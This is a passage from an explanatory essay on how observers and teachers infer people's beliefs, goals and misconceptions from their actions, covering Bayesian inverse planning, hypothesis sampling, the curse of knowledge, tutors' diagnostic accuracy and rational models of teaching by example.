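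In each of 73 scenes, sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find behind the building. In a second experiment, 176 online volunteers saw only the buildings and the path a man took, and had to work out where three food carts were. They knew that he preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A and B might be closed. In one scene, he sees what is to the north, goes to look west, then comes back and eats at the north cart. People concluded that B was to the north and A to the west. If he had found C to the west, he would have gone on to look for A in the east. Since he didn't, he must have found A closed.

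The 2017 paper compared the full model with two simplified versions and a set of motion cues. One assumed that the walker always knows the truth, and the other assumed that walking takes no effort. The motion cues linked movement towards or away from a place directly to ratings, without reference to mental states.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
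| Walker knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Both simplified versions failed almost completely on beliefs. If walking takes no effort, a long detour around a building reveals little about what the walker hoped to find there.

The column for beliefs bears most directly on teaching, but it gives the weakest support for the full model, since motion cues matched people's ratings equally well. Baker and colleagues point out that the motion-cue predictions mostly fell into two clusters, with little variation inside each. The cues also had an advantage, because the researchers tuned ten weights to people's ratings in the first experiment and then needed 48 new ones for the second. Even so, someone who had learned a few associations between movement and belief could have done well on the first task without thinking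 about the student's plans. The second experiment, with the hidden carts, is better evidence for the full model, because the cues did much worse there even with 48 weights. In *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust*, Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger likewise found that four- and five-year-olds could infer what people knew from their behaviour even when the superficial cues were the same for everyone.

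People can make these inferences without weighing every combination of beliefs and desires at once. Baker and colleagues suggest that an observer could first use the student's whole path to infer what he wants, and then infer from that what he must have expected. This would be much less work, and a teacher could do something similar by first deciding what a pupil is trying to do.

People also don't report everything they could infer. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025), participants watched a player search boxes for keys that opened doors, then ranked three statements about what the player believed was in the boxes. The best single predictor of their rankings was how much each belief had helped cause the player's actions. A teacher describing what a pupil thinks is probably selective in the same way, and may leave out false beliefs that haven't yet affected the pupil's work.

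The approach also applies to actions other than walking. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* used a television game show in which two players each choose to split a pot of money or try to steal it. Observers saw one player's choice and judged how much that player cared about money and reputation, and what the player expected the opponent to do. A model that inferred these motives and expectations from the choice closely matched the observers' judgements.

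### From routes to misconceptions

A teacher has often set the goal and wants to know how the pupil thinks it can be reached. Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, adapted inverse planning to this case. They treat the learner's goal as known and infer the transition model, which is what the learner believes each action will do. If $T$ is one possible set of beliefs, then

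$$P(T \mid a_{1 \ldots n}, s_{1 \ldots n}) \propto P(T)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, T)$$

The prior $P(T)$ can reflect how common each misconception is, for example by using counts of faulty subtraction procedures. Each action then adds evidence, and nobody has to mark it right or wrong.

Rafferty and colleagues tested this on 25 people who learned to fly a simulated spaceship by pressing buttons. Each button either usually moved the ship in a particular direction or moved it in a random one, and people had to try the buttons to learn what they did. Six times, they planned a series of button presses to take the ship to a new place and stated what they thought each button did. The model used only the plans to infer what people believed about the buttons they had used, and its best guess matched their stated beliefs in 73% of the plans.

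Some of the misses were probably unavoidable. Suppose the ship has to go one square up and one to the right, and a learner presses blue and then red. She may think that blue means up and red means right, or the reverse, and both beliefs fit what she did. In cases like this, the model tended to give similar probability to each set of beliefs that fit. A tutor can use those probabilities to see when it needs to set another problem. If the ship only has to go up, the learner will show which button she thinks moves it up.

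Rafferty and colleagues also applied the method to an educational game about cell biology, using data from 127 students at seven schools. The player is a microbe that has to survive by buying mitochondria, which release energy from food, and chloroplasts, which capture energy from sunlight. For the level that introduces sunlight, the researchers used the model to infer how many of each part a student thought was ideal, based on what the student bought and when they tried to play the level. These inferred beliefs predicted how well the students did on a later test of the subject. Students who seemed to favour moderate numbers of both parts did best, which makes sense because the microbe needs both but wastes resources if it has too many.

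The spaceship task is the better test of whether the method infers beliefs correctly, because people said what they believed. In the microbe game, nobody asked the students how many mitochondria they thought were ideal. The test scores show that the model's inferences are related to understanding, but students who understand more biology may also play more carefully or give up less easily.

A later paper by the same researchers, *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015), reports two laboratory experiments in which the model recovered people's beliefs about as accurately as human observers did. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a tutor, but the environment was simple, and human observers can be wrong. Like the model, they can't distinguish between two beliefs that lead to the same actions. Rafferty's dissertation, *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge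 Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, adds that feedback from the model made people learn more efficiently. It also describes a way to predict, before anyone plays a game, how much it will reveal about its players. In a game about learning concepts, the best designs yielded up to twice as much information as one chosen without this method. *Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning* (Rafferty and Griffiths, 2014) extended the approach of inferring knowledge from actions to pupils' step-by-step solutions of equations.

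*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) argues that many of people's mistakes are close to the best choice given what they wrongly believe about how the world works. Earlier methods for inferring people's goals mostly attributed mistakes to random noise or a known bias. If a machine first infers what a person believes, it can better infer the person's goal.

### Reading what someone left behind

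Unlike these observers, a teacher marking homework can't watch the learner act, and has to infer the actions as well as the thoughts behind them. Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger, in *The Signature of All Things*, studied a simple case of this with 35 children aged four to six. The children saw pairs of pictures of dressers with different drawers left open. They had to match one picture to someone who knew exactly where an object was, knew roughly where it was, had no idea, remembered partway through the search, or was just playing.

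The pictures show open drawers but no people, so the children had to think about what each person would have done and how the drawers would look afterwards. Someone who knew where to look would probably leave one drawer open, while someone with no idea might leave most of them open. Someone who remembered partway through might open a few in order and then jump to the right one. Pelz and colleagues found that the children could match people's knowledge to the drawers they had left open. They also compared the children's choices with a version of inverse planning for unseen actions.

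Such a model needs one more step. If $e$ is the evidence left behind and $k$ is the person's knowledge, the likelihood has to cover every series of actions that could have produced the evidence:

$$P(e \mid k) = \sum_{\text{actions}} P(e \mid \text{actions})\,P(\text{actions} \mid k)$$

*Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction* reports that a model reconstructing unseen actions matched people's judgements better than one relying on simple cues.

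The boy's answer of 3,191 was evidence of this kind. Any series of steps that ends in 3,191 could have produced it, and his scratch sheet would have ruled out most of them. This is a good reason for teachers to ask pupils to show their working, even when the answer is right.

### Where the method breaks down

Inverse planning assumes that people choose roughly sensibly. The softmax rule allows only for random mistakes that become rarer as they become more serious, and many real mistakes don't fit either condition. If the woman knows about the shortcut but goes the long way half the time out of habit, the probability that she doesn't know falls from 95% to 67%, so an observer who ignores habit will be much too confident. Baker and colleagues largely avoided this problem in the food truck study by leaving out five of their original 78 scenes, in which the walker's behaviour didn't fit a rational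 agent. They accept that people may expect others to be more rational than they really are.

People can also know something without using it. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) points out that people with limited time and attention often plan with a simplified version of a task. The woman may know about the shortcut but not think of it that morning, in which case she needs only a reminder. The same is true of a pupil who can borrow in subtraction but forgets to in the middle of a long problem. An observer also has to infer the simplified version a person is using, which adds another possible explanation for every act.

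Learners are particularly hard to read because they explore. A student in the microbe game might buy twenty chloroplasts just to see what happens, and a model that assumes she is trying to survive will wrongly infer that she thinks twenty is a good number. Baker and colleagues' model can explain some information-seeking, such as a student walking around a building to see which truck is there, because the information helps the student get lunch. But the model doesn't include finding something out as a separate goal. An observer of an exploring learner may also need to work out what she is trying to learn. In *Inferring epistemic intention in simulated physical microworlds* (2022), 110 adults watched recordings of players pushing objects around on a screen and had to say whether the players were trying to find out which object was heavier or to identify a magnet-like force between two of them.

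Exploring also changes what the learner knows. The product formula for the spaceship assumes that beliefs stay fixed over a series of actions, which is reasonable within a single flight plan but not over a whole lesson. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, note that standard methods for inferring preferences make the same assumption. In some small examples, they found that allowing for learning can improve the inference. For a teacher, an early mistake should count for less once the pupil has had a chance to learn from it.

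An observer who doesn't know a learner's goal can misread even a perfectly rational learner, because any series of actions fits the goal of doing exactly those actions. Bayes' rule limits this problem, since complicated goals have lower priors and so require strong evidence. Baker and colleagues saw this in their third experiment, where people inferred a hidden stop only when the detour was large or the alien kept repeating it. But in a classroom the rival goals are often ordinary ones, such as finishing early, pleasing the teacher or avoiding looking stupid, and pupils who are set a task may not adopt its goal.

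Some of those goals lead pupils to hide what they know. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* examines what happens when people realize that others draw conclusions from their actions. House buyers, for example, pretend not to be very interested to get a better price, and sellers learn to ignore the pretense. A pupil who nods along to an explanation he hasn't followed does something similar. The teacher can allow for this by treating nods as weak evidence, but then nods from pupils who did understand become less useful too.

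The calculation can also require a lot of computation. With four choices at each step, there are more than a million possible ten-step sequences. Planning methods avoid listing every path by computing the value of each state once, but they have to repeat this computation for every hypothesis about what the person wants and believes. Twenty possible misconceptions and five possible goals make a hundred separate planning problems. The computation grows further when the person is unsure about the world, because the planner then needs a value for every state of belief she might be in. Exact planning of this kind is intractable in general, so the food truck models used approximations.

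*Inferring Knowledge from Behavior in Search-and-rescue Tasks*, by Yang, Anderson and colleagues, shows how much simplification a more realistic task can require. Its 54 participants searched a collapsed office building in the video game Minecraft for injured people. A device beeped outside each room to indicate whether there were victims inside, but only 18 participants knew what the beeps meant. To infer who knew, the researchers reduced people's movements to which room they chose next. Their model correctly classified 72% of those who knew what the beeps meant and 61% of those who didn't. That is better than chance, but it classified only 35 of the 54 people correctly, while guessing that nobody knew would have got 36 right.

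This was a choice between just two hypotheses, but a teacher of subtraction has to consider dozens of faulty procedures. Calculation also can't identify a procedure that isn't on the teacher's list.

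## Where the hypotheses come from, and what happens when the right one is missing

When the right explanation isn't on a teacher's list, Bayes' rule still divides all the belief among the explanations that are, so a wrong one can look almost certain just because it fits better than the others.

Take the boy who added 2,975 and 1,828 and got 3,191. Suppose his teacher considers just two explanations and gives them even odds. One is that the boy makes mistakes at random. He could stumble into perhaps a thousand wrong answers, so the chance of this particular one is about 0.001. The other is that he subtracted by mistake. That would give 1,147, so the chance of 3,191 is tiny, say 0.00001. The posterior for random mistakes is

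$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.00001} \approx 99\%$$

Neither explanation is any good. Random mistakes win because they could produce anything. The boy's actual rule, writing down the carry digit and forgetting the units, would give 3,191 perhaps nine times in ten. If the teacher had thought of it and put its prior at only 1%, against 99% for random mistakes, its posterior would have been

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 90\%$$

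The denominator in Bayes' rule is the overall probability of the child's answer. If the teacher's two explanations start out equally likely, that probability is about 0.0005, or one in two thousand. This was a warning that another explanation was probably missing. But a teacher who already thinks a boy is erratic expects strange answers from him and has little reason to look further.

### How people come up with explanations

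In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017) separate generating hypotheses from evaluating them. Many studies have found that people come close to Bayes' rule when they are given the full set of hypotheses, at least in tasks that resemble everyday judgement. When people have to generate the hypotheses themselves, they think of only some, and their judgements go wrong in predictable ways.

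Dasgupta and colleagues cite the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who began by assuming that planets move in circles and tried several other shapes before he arrived at the ellipse. They say he failed to generate the right hypothesis. But he also misjudged a hypothesis he already had. He had tried an oval and rejected it, and he worked for another seven years before he tried an ellipse and realized that the two were equivalent.

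A teacher can fail in either way, and the two failures look the same from outside. One way to tell them apart is to suggest the missing explanation to the teacher. If the boy's teacher says "of course" and asks for the scratch sheet, he had never thought of it. If he says "no, that boy's just careless", he needs more evidence, and a longer list of possible errors won't help him much.

Some hypotheses come from memory. A child's answer reminds the teacher of an earlier child and of what explained that child's answer. People can also build new explanations by combining simpler parts. A teacher who had never seen the boy's error could in principle have thought of it by changing one step of the correct procedure. But a procedure has many steps, and each can go wrong in many ways, so nobody tries every possibility.

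Dasgupta and colleagues propose that the mind samples from this enormous set. Their model uses a method from statistics called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The reasoner starts with one hypothesis, $h$, and thinks of another, $h'$, which is usually similar. If the new one explains the data $d$ better, allowing for its prior, the reasoner moves to it. If it is worse, the reasoner still moves to it some of the time:

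$$P(\text{move to } h') = \min\left[1,\ \frac{P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}\right]$$

This needs only a comparison between two hypotheses at a time, so the reasoner never has to add up the weights of the whole hypothesis space. For the child who wrote 50 − 23 = 33 and then 81 − 38 = 43, the weights came to 36 for copying the bottom digit under a zero and about 2.5 for taking the smaller digit from the larger. A teacher who starts with smaller-from-larger and then thinks of copying will always move to it. If she is at copying and thinks of smaller-from-larger, she moves back only 2.5/36, or about 7%, of the time. If she kept doing this for long enough, she would spend about 94% of her time at copying, which is its posterior probability.

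People don't keep sampling hypotheses for long. After the first answer alone, copying had a posterior of 24%. A teacher who draws three independent samples from that posterior has a 0.76³, or roughly 44%, chance of never thinking of copying. For a faulty procedure with a posterior of 1%, the chance of missing it is 97%. The real chances of missing them are probably higher, because in this model each new hypothesis tends to resemble the last one, so three samples cover a narrower range of hypotheses than three independent draws would.

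The model also predicts that a question's wording will affect the answer, because the wording determines where the search starts. People judge a possibility more likely when its description mentions typical examples and less likely when it mentions odd ones. If someone asks a teacher how likely it is that a pupil has "trouble with carrying, such as forgetting to carry the one", she will probably give a higher figure than if the example is a bizarre error she has never seen. Dasgupta and colleagues produced both effects in the same kind of experiment. Their predictions about time pressure and mental load, which matter more for a busy classroom, were only partly successful.

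A sampler like this starts afresh with every problem, which people seem unlikely to do because it would waste a lot of effort. They may instead reuse earlier inferences, a strategy computer scientists call amortized inference. This could explain how experienced teachers come to recognize common errors on sight.

People also need somewhere to start when nothing similar comes to mind, and they know their own thinking best. *Does Teaching Experience Help?* (Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues, 2011) draws on Nickerson's 1999 theory that people first assume the other person knows what they themselves know. They then adjust for the sort of person it is, such as a twelve-year-old who hasn't done biology, and finally for what that particular person says and does. This fits the sampling account rather well. If a teacher's search starts from her own understanding, moves in small steps and stops early,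 her guess will still be close to that understanding.

### Teaching a stranger how a machine works

It is hard to tell from an ordinary lesson whether a teacher missed an explanation or just explained badly. Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018), in *When teaching breaks down*, designed a task simple enough to separate the two. A machine lights up when blocks B and E are both on top of it, and blocks A, C and D make no difference. The researchers told twenty online volunteers this rule and asked each to write between 3 and 20 examples that would teach it to someone who knew nothing about the machine. The volunteers wrote 8.2 examples on average. Their average confidence that a learner would get the rule was 6.05 out of 7, and no one gave a rating below 5.

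Ten learners then saw each teacher's examples, 200 learners in all. They had to say whether each of the 31 possible combinations of blocks would turn the machine on, and to explain how it worked. Only half made no more than one mistake. The other half were right on 70.6% of the combinations, which Aboody and colleagues take as a sign that they had partly understood. That seems generous, because B and E are both present in only 8 of the 31 combinations, so someone who said that the machine never turns on would score 74%.

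The learners' explanations are more informative. Of the 200, 104 gave the correct rule. Another 42 realized that some combination of blocks was needed but named the wrong one, and 45 had the wrong kind of idea. Some of these thought that the distance between the blocks mattered, or that the blocks had to spell an English word, as B and E do. The remaining nine said nothing useful.

To find out whether the examples were the problem, the researchers gave them to a model learner that used Bayes' rule, assumed the teacher was trying to help, and considered only the hypotheses they chose. With 30 hypotheses, consisting of single blocks and pairs joined by "and" or "or", it recovered the rule from 15 of the 20 teachers' examples, but this fell to 5 with 120 hypotheses, which included rules that mix "and" with "or". It never rated a wrong rule above the right one, but too many wrong rules fitted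 the examples equally well.

For example, suppose a teacher shows that B and E together turn the machine on, but that neither does alone. If the learner considers only single blocks and pairs, "B and E" is the only rule that fits. If she also considers mixed rules with three blocks, nine others also fit, including "B together with either C or E" and "either A, or B and E together". The teacher could rule out all nine with two more examples in which the machine stays off, one with every block except E and one with every block except B.

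Those two examples and the one with just B and E are enough to exclude every other rule built from "and" and "or". Aboody and colleagues conclude that the teachers chose good examples but didn't provide enough of them. But three examples would have been enough, and the teachers gave about eight, so the number doesn't seem to have been the main problem. A teacher has no obvious reason to show that nothing happens with four blocks on the machine unless she has imagined a learner who thinks something might.

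In a second study, 200 new learners saw the same examples, but first saw how two similar machines worked. One needed a single block out of three, and the other needed three blocks out of six. This was meant to stop them considering things like spelling and distance. It worked, and 75% gave the correct rule, compared with 52% in the first study. Explanations of the wrong sort fell from 45 to 7. The average score on the 31 combinations rose from about 85% (calculated from the first study's figures) to 92%.

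Explanations that named the wrong combination of blocks fell only slightly, from 42 to 39. So the warm-up removed ideas unrelated to which blocks were present, but the teachers' examples still didn't distinguish between combinations well enough for some learners. The warm-up may also have helped by giving learners practice with a machine that needs several blocks at once.

The teachers never heard from their learners, which makes the task harder than most real teaching. The studies also don't show whether the teachers failed to think of the other rules, or thought of them and assumed that no learner would believe them. Aboody and colleagues suggest showing teachers a range of rules and asking how likely a learner would be to consider each. *When Naïve Pedagogy Breaks Down* (Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, 2023), the later journal version, keeps the main conclusion that adults choose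 sensibly how to teach but misjudge what learners believe.

In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (2025), people learned the patterns underlying a set of sequences better from human teachers' examples than from those of a model of teaching. The standard models apparently leave out something that human teachers expect about how learners will interpret an example.

### The curse of knowledge

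The block teachers knew the answer, which may have made the other possibilities hard for them to see. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge: people who know something tend to overestimate how much others know or will easily see. It affects people's guesses about whether others will understand an idiom, detect sarcasm or know how a historical event turned out.

The obvious explanation is that people can't set aside what they know. Another is that learning something destroys the evidence they would need to judge how hard it is. Tullis and Feder (2022) tested these against each other in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*. In their first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions. After each one, they saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying. They then went through the same questions twice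 more. A separate group of 100 students had already answered the questions to establish their difficulty, getting 44% right on average.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Seconds per question | 10.6 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Average estimate for other students | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Correlation between estimates and real difficulty | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

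As the students learned the answers, they overestimated what others knew by more and became worse at telling hard questions from easy ones. The changes were small, but the students had studied for only a few minutes.

In the first round, a student who doesn't know an answer, or takes twenty seconds to remember it, has good evidence that the question is hard. By the third round she knows nearly all the answers and gives them quickly, so the hard questions feel much like the easy ones. Tullis and Feder found that students relied on their own experience less as it became less useful. If the problem were that they couldn't ignore it, they would have relied on it too heavily. In a later experiment, making them rely on it even less didn't make their estimates more accurate.

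This would explain why neither explicit warnings about the bias nor rewards for overcoming it made a difference in earlier studies that Tullis and Feder cite. A teacher who tries hard to forget that she knows how to carry still won't know what the boy is doing instead.

Educators often call the same problem the expert blind spot, in which people who know a subject well stop noticing which parts of it beginners find hard. Someone who has carried digits for thirty years, for example, may not think of "which digit do I write down?" as a separate question. Being too optimistic about a class as a whole is a fairly mild fault, since the teacher can slow down. Misjudging which parts are hard is worse, because she will spend the lesson on the wrong ones.

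Aboody and colleagues raise the possibility that teachers imagine a beginner's ideas by remembering their own. If so, people who learned something recently should teach it better, because they still remember the mistaken ideas they had. But knowing less about a topic doesn't solve the problem, since instructors who have to teach an unfamiliar topic also struggle to predict students' misconceptions.

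The curse of knowledge may be weaker than its name suggests. According to *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), even adults do worse at a version of the false-belief task when they know how things turned out. But the encyclopedia article *Curse of knowledge* describes later work with larger samples, which put the effect at less than half the size first reported. Adults don't always overestimate, either. *Does the public know what researchers know?* cites evidence that they tend to underestimate young children's abilities, especially those that nobody can observe directly, such as memory span. A teacher therefore can't correct for the bias just by assuming that every pupil knows less than he seems to.

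### How well tutors and teachers read their pupils

Unlike the block teachers, a private tutor can watch the pupil and ask questions. In an influential 2004 study by Chi, Siler and Jeong, college students tutored eighth-graders on the human circulatory system for an hour and a half to two hours. According to Aboody and colleagues, the tutors still overestimated how much their pupils knew, and sometimes failed to notice, diagnose or correct misconceptions. Herppich and colleagues report that the tutors overestimated what pupils had right and underestimated what they had wrong. Chi, Siler and Jeong attributed this to the tutors judging pupils against their own correct understanding.

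Jeong, Siler and Chi (1997) had already measured this in *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?* Eleven undergraduates in biology or nursing each tutored two eighth-graders, one however they liked and the other only by prompting the pupil to explain more. Twice during each session, the pupil drew the path of the blood and talked it through, while the tutor separately drew what they thought the pupil believed. The results cover 15 of the 22 pairs because equipment failed in the rest.

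Tutors were moderately good at spotting gaps. When a pupil was missing one of the 38 correct pieces of knowledge the researchers had listed, the tutor knew it was missing 63% of the time. But the tutors noticed only 7% of the pupils' wrong ideas, and those who taught however they liked noticed none.

Jeong and colleagues also sorted the drawings into seven overall pictures of how blood circulates. Tutors identified the pupil's picture 82% of the time when it was correct and 15% of the time when it wasn't. Most of that 82% probably doesn't reflect skill. The percentages are consistent with 30 drawings, 17 of which showed the correct picture. On those numbers, the tutors were right about 16 drawings, and they would have been right about 17 if they had always assumed the pupil had the correct picture.

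There were only a few tutors, all novices, but it is striking how little all that conversation added. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the tutors seem to have assumed that pupils knew whatever they had been told. The tutors did better when they could only prompt, but that was always their second session, so practice may have helped too. Pupils still learn a lot from tutoring. In *Learning from human tutoring*, Chi, Siler and colleagues call it very effective and consider whether the benefit comes from what tutors do, what students work out for themselves, or the exchange between them.

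Herppich and colleagues tested whether experienced teachers are better at judging what pupils understand. They compared 21 biology teachers, who had taught for 13 years on average, with 25 biology students. Each tutored one seventh-grader on the circulatory system. The two groups knew the topic about equally well, so any difference should have come from experience. Halfway through and at the end, the pupil drew the path of the blood and the tutor drew what he thought the pupil would draw. The researchers scored the drawings from 0 to 11, with 10 or more counting as correct.

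At the end, the pupils taught by teachers scored 8.05, but their teachers had estimated 10.00. The pupils tutored by university students scored 7.84, but their tutors had estimated 10.12. So both groups wrongly thought the typical pupil had understood, and 13 years of teaching had made no significant difference.

Experience did help in other ways. The university students increasingly overestimated their pupils as the session went on, while the teachers' error stayed about the same. The teachers also had a fair idea of how accurate their judgements were, and the students had none. That could be useful, since a teacher who knows his guess is shaky can ask another question before acting on it. In a further analysis of the same sessions, the teachers were better at judging how many of the relevant concepts a pupil knew. They seem to have had a better sense of how much pupils understood, but not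 of what pupils believed instead.

Classroom teachers show a similar pattern. Herppich and colleagues cite a 1989 review by Hoge and Coladarci for the finding that teachers are fairly accurate about how a pupil performs relative to the class. They are often too optimistic about a pupil's absolute performance. A teacher may know that Anna is ahead of Ben and still be wrong in thinking that both can carry. Teachers can rank pupils without any hypotheses about what Ben is doing, so ranking them well is weak evidence that a teacher could explain Ben's mistakes.

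How closely teachers consider an individual pupil also depends on the stakes. In another study that Herppich and colleagues describe, teachers who thought they were only forming a general impression of a fictitious pupil paid most attention to stereotypical information. When they thought they had to make an important recommendation, they paid more attention to the individual. University students didn't shift their attention in this way.

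### Would a list of common errors help?

If experience alone doesn't fill the gap, it might help teachers to learn the common misconceptions directly. The work by Dasgupta and colleagues gives some reason to expect this to help. With a list, a teacher only has to choose between explanations, which is easier than thinking them up. The boy's teacher might never have thought of the boy's rule, but if it had been on a list, he could have tested it in under a minute.

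The best evidence that this matters for learning is still the correlation Sadler and colleagues found between how well science teachers predicted wrong answers and how much their students learned. To test whether a list of misconceptions would help, researchers could give one to a randomly chosen half of a group of teachers, then measure how often all the teachers identify what a pupil wrongly believes and how much their pupils learn. It would be important to measure both, because the tutors noticed 7% of wrong ideas even with the pupil in front of them the whole time, and a teacher who knows every misconception on the list may still not look for one in a child who nods and says he understands.

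A list of errors can also mislead a teacher. People give a hypothesis a higher probability when someone else supplies it than when they think of it themselves, so a teacher may believe a printed diagnosis too readily. The risk is greatest when a pupil's error isn't on the list but sometimes produces the same answer as one that is. Half the sums in an exercise might fit the printed error, and the teacher could attribute the rest to carelessness.

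## Choosing what to teach once the learner's knowledge is guessed

Even a good diagnosis doesn't tell a teacher what to do next. The teacher is usually still unsure which explanation is right, and there is rarely time for every lesson that might help. Decision theory has a standard way of choosing. For each possible lesson, work out how much better the learner would do with it under each hypothesis, then average these gains, weighting each by how probable the hypothesis is:

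$$G(\ell) = \sum_h P(h \mid d)\,\big[V(h,\ell) - V(h,\text{no lesson})\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is a lesson, $d$ is what the learner has done so far, and $V(h,\ell)$ is how well a learner who fits hypothesis $h$ would do after the lesson. The teacher picks the lesson with the highest expected gain, or does nothing if no lesson is worth the time it takes.

Telling her about the shortcut saves the woman who walked to the station the long way 3, but only if she doesn't already know about it and has no errand, which has a probability of about 0.66. If she has an errand, she will go the long way anyway, and if she already knows about the shortcut, she learns nothing. The expected gain from telling her is therefore 0.66 × 3, or about 2. An observer who forgot about errands would have put the probability that she didn't know about the shortcut at 0.95 and the gain at nearly 3.

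Suppose the observer then sees her post a letter. Telling her about the shortcut can no longer help with today's trip, but there is still a 53% chance that she doesn't know about it, so telling her could help tomorrow. If the chance of another errand tomorrow is 0.2, the chance of no errand is 0.8, and the expected gain for that trip is 0.53 × 0.8 × 3, or about 1.3.

The best lesson doesn't always match the likeliest hypothesis. After a child writes 50 − 23 = 33, the probabilities were 76% for taking the smaller digit from the larger and 24% for copying the bottom digit under a zero. Say that a lesson aimed at one of these procedures is worth 10 if the child has it and nothing otherwise, while explaining borrowing from the beginning is worth 8 in either case. (These values are invented.) The expected gains are:

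| Lesson | After 50 − 23 = 33 | After 81 − 38 = 43 as well |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at smaller-from-larger | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| Aimed at copying under a zero | 2.4 | 9.4 |
| Borrowing from the beginning | 8.0 | 8.0 |

After one answer, a general lesson is slightly better than a lesson on the most likely error. After two answers, the teacher is sure enough to go straight to the problem with zeros.

The hard part in practice is deciding what $V$ should be. A saving of 3 on a walk is easy to measure, but a teacher has to judge whether a pupil is better off if he can now subtract but has come to hate arithmetic. Researchers mostly avoid this question by studying tasks in which the teacher only wants the learner to reach the right answer. The value of a lesson is then the probability the learner assigns to that answer afterwards.

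### When the learner knows that someone is teaching

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, apply this idea to teaching by example. Their teacher knows the correct hypothesis $h$ and tends to pick the examples $d$ that make the learner believe it most:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto \big(P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)\big)^{\alpha}$$

The parameter α sets how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. When α is 0, the teacher picks at random from all the true examples, and when it is very large, the teacher uses only the best ones. It has the same function as β in the softmax rule. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout.

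The learner uses Bayes' rule, but she knows that a teacher picked the examples, so her likelihood is the teacher's own rule for choosing:

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) = \frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Each equation contains the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks true examples at random, and work out what a learner would conclude from each. The next step is to work out which examples a helpful teacher would pick for that learner, and then what a learner who expected those choices would conclude. These last two steps are repeated until the numbers stop changing.

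Shafto and colleagues illustrate this with a small game about line segments. The game can be pictured as a strip of three squares, where the teacher has in mind an unbroken run of one, two or three squares. There are six possible runs, and the teacher can label two squares as "in" or "out".

If all three squares are in the run, the teacher could label the left two, the right two or the two ends. Labelling the ends shows that the middle square is in too, because the run is unbroken. Either neighbouring pair leaves the learner unsure whether the third square is in. After one round of reasoning, the teacher labels the ends half the time and each neighbouring pair a quarter of the time.

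Suppose the learner sees that the left square is in and the right one is out. The answer could be the left square alone or the left two, and at first these seem equally likely. But a teacher who meant the left square alone could have made that clear by labelling the middle square "out", while a teacher who meant the left two had no example that would settle it. A learner who considers what the teacher would otherwise have done should therefore lean towards two squares. Working through the equations raises the probability she gives to that answer from 50% to 63% to 69%, and it keeps rising towards certainty.

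In the rectangle game, the teacher has a rectangle in mind and labels points as inside or outside it. A learner who got points at random would need six particular ones to be certain of the rectangle, four just outside the edges and two inside, in opposite corners. A teacher can usually convey it with only the two inside points. The learner reasons that the teacher would have put the points further apart if the rectangle were any bigger, so she draws the smallest rectangle that contains both. The teacher chooses the corners because he expects her to reason this way.

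The six-by-six grid that Shafto and colleagues used for their predictions makes it easy to calculate how much a learner gains from knowing that someone is teaching her. Rectangles on the grid can be two to five squares long on each side. Suppose the teacher has in mind a three-by-three square, one square in from the corner of the board, and marks two of its opposite corners. There are 25 rectangles that contain both points. A learner who thinks the points fell at random anywhere on the board, and happened to land inside the rectangle, considers all 25 equally likely and gives the right one a 4% chance. If she thinks the points were drawn at random from inside the rectangle, she favours small rectangles and gives the right one about one chance in eight. She has a strong reason to choose it only if she thinks a teacher picked the points.

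The equations assume that the teacher knows which hypotheses the learner is considering and how plausible she finds each. The teachers who explained the block machine with eight examples were wrong about this. A teacher who is unsure can combine the two rules and average the learner's belief in the truth over the kinds of learner she might be. For example, there might be an even chance that the learner takes the two corner points for random points on the board. If she would otherwise be certain of the right rectangle, her average belief in it after seeing them is only about 52%. Some points outside the rectangle would then be well worth adding.

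### Three experiments

Shafto and colleagues first tested the model by having 73 undergraduates play the rectangle game. Eighteen of them taught before they learned. They saw rectangles on a screen and clicked on points to help an imagined learner. After an adjustment for area, 87% of the points they chose inside the rectangles were in the corners, and 97% of the points outside were in the nearest of three bands around the edge.

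When learners saw two points inside a hidden rectangle and believed a teacher had chosen them, they tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners. A second group, who picked their own points and asked whether they were inside, did not show this tendency. The two groups also saw different points, which weakens the evidence that their beliefs about who chose the points caused the difference.

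The next experiment fixed that problem. It used 27 cards, each with a line on it, and most of the lines were of medium length. 28 people each picked three cards to teach someone how the lengths varied. Nearly half picked one of the six shortest, one of the six longest and one in between, as the model predicts. Three cards drawn at random would give that mix only 18% of the time.

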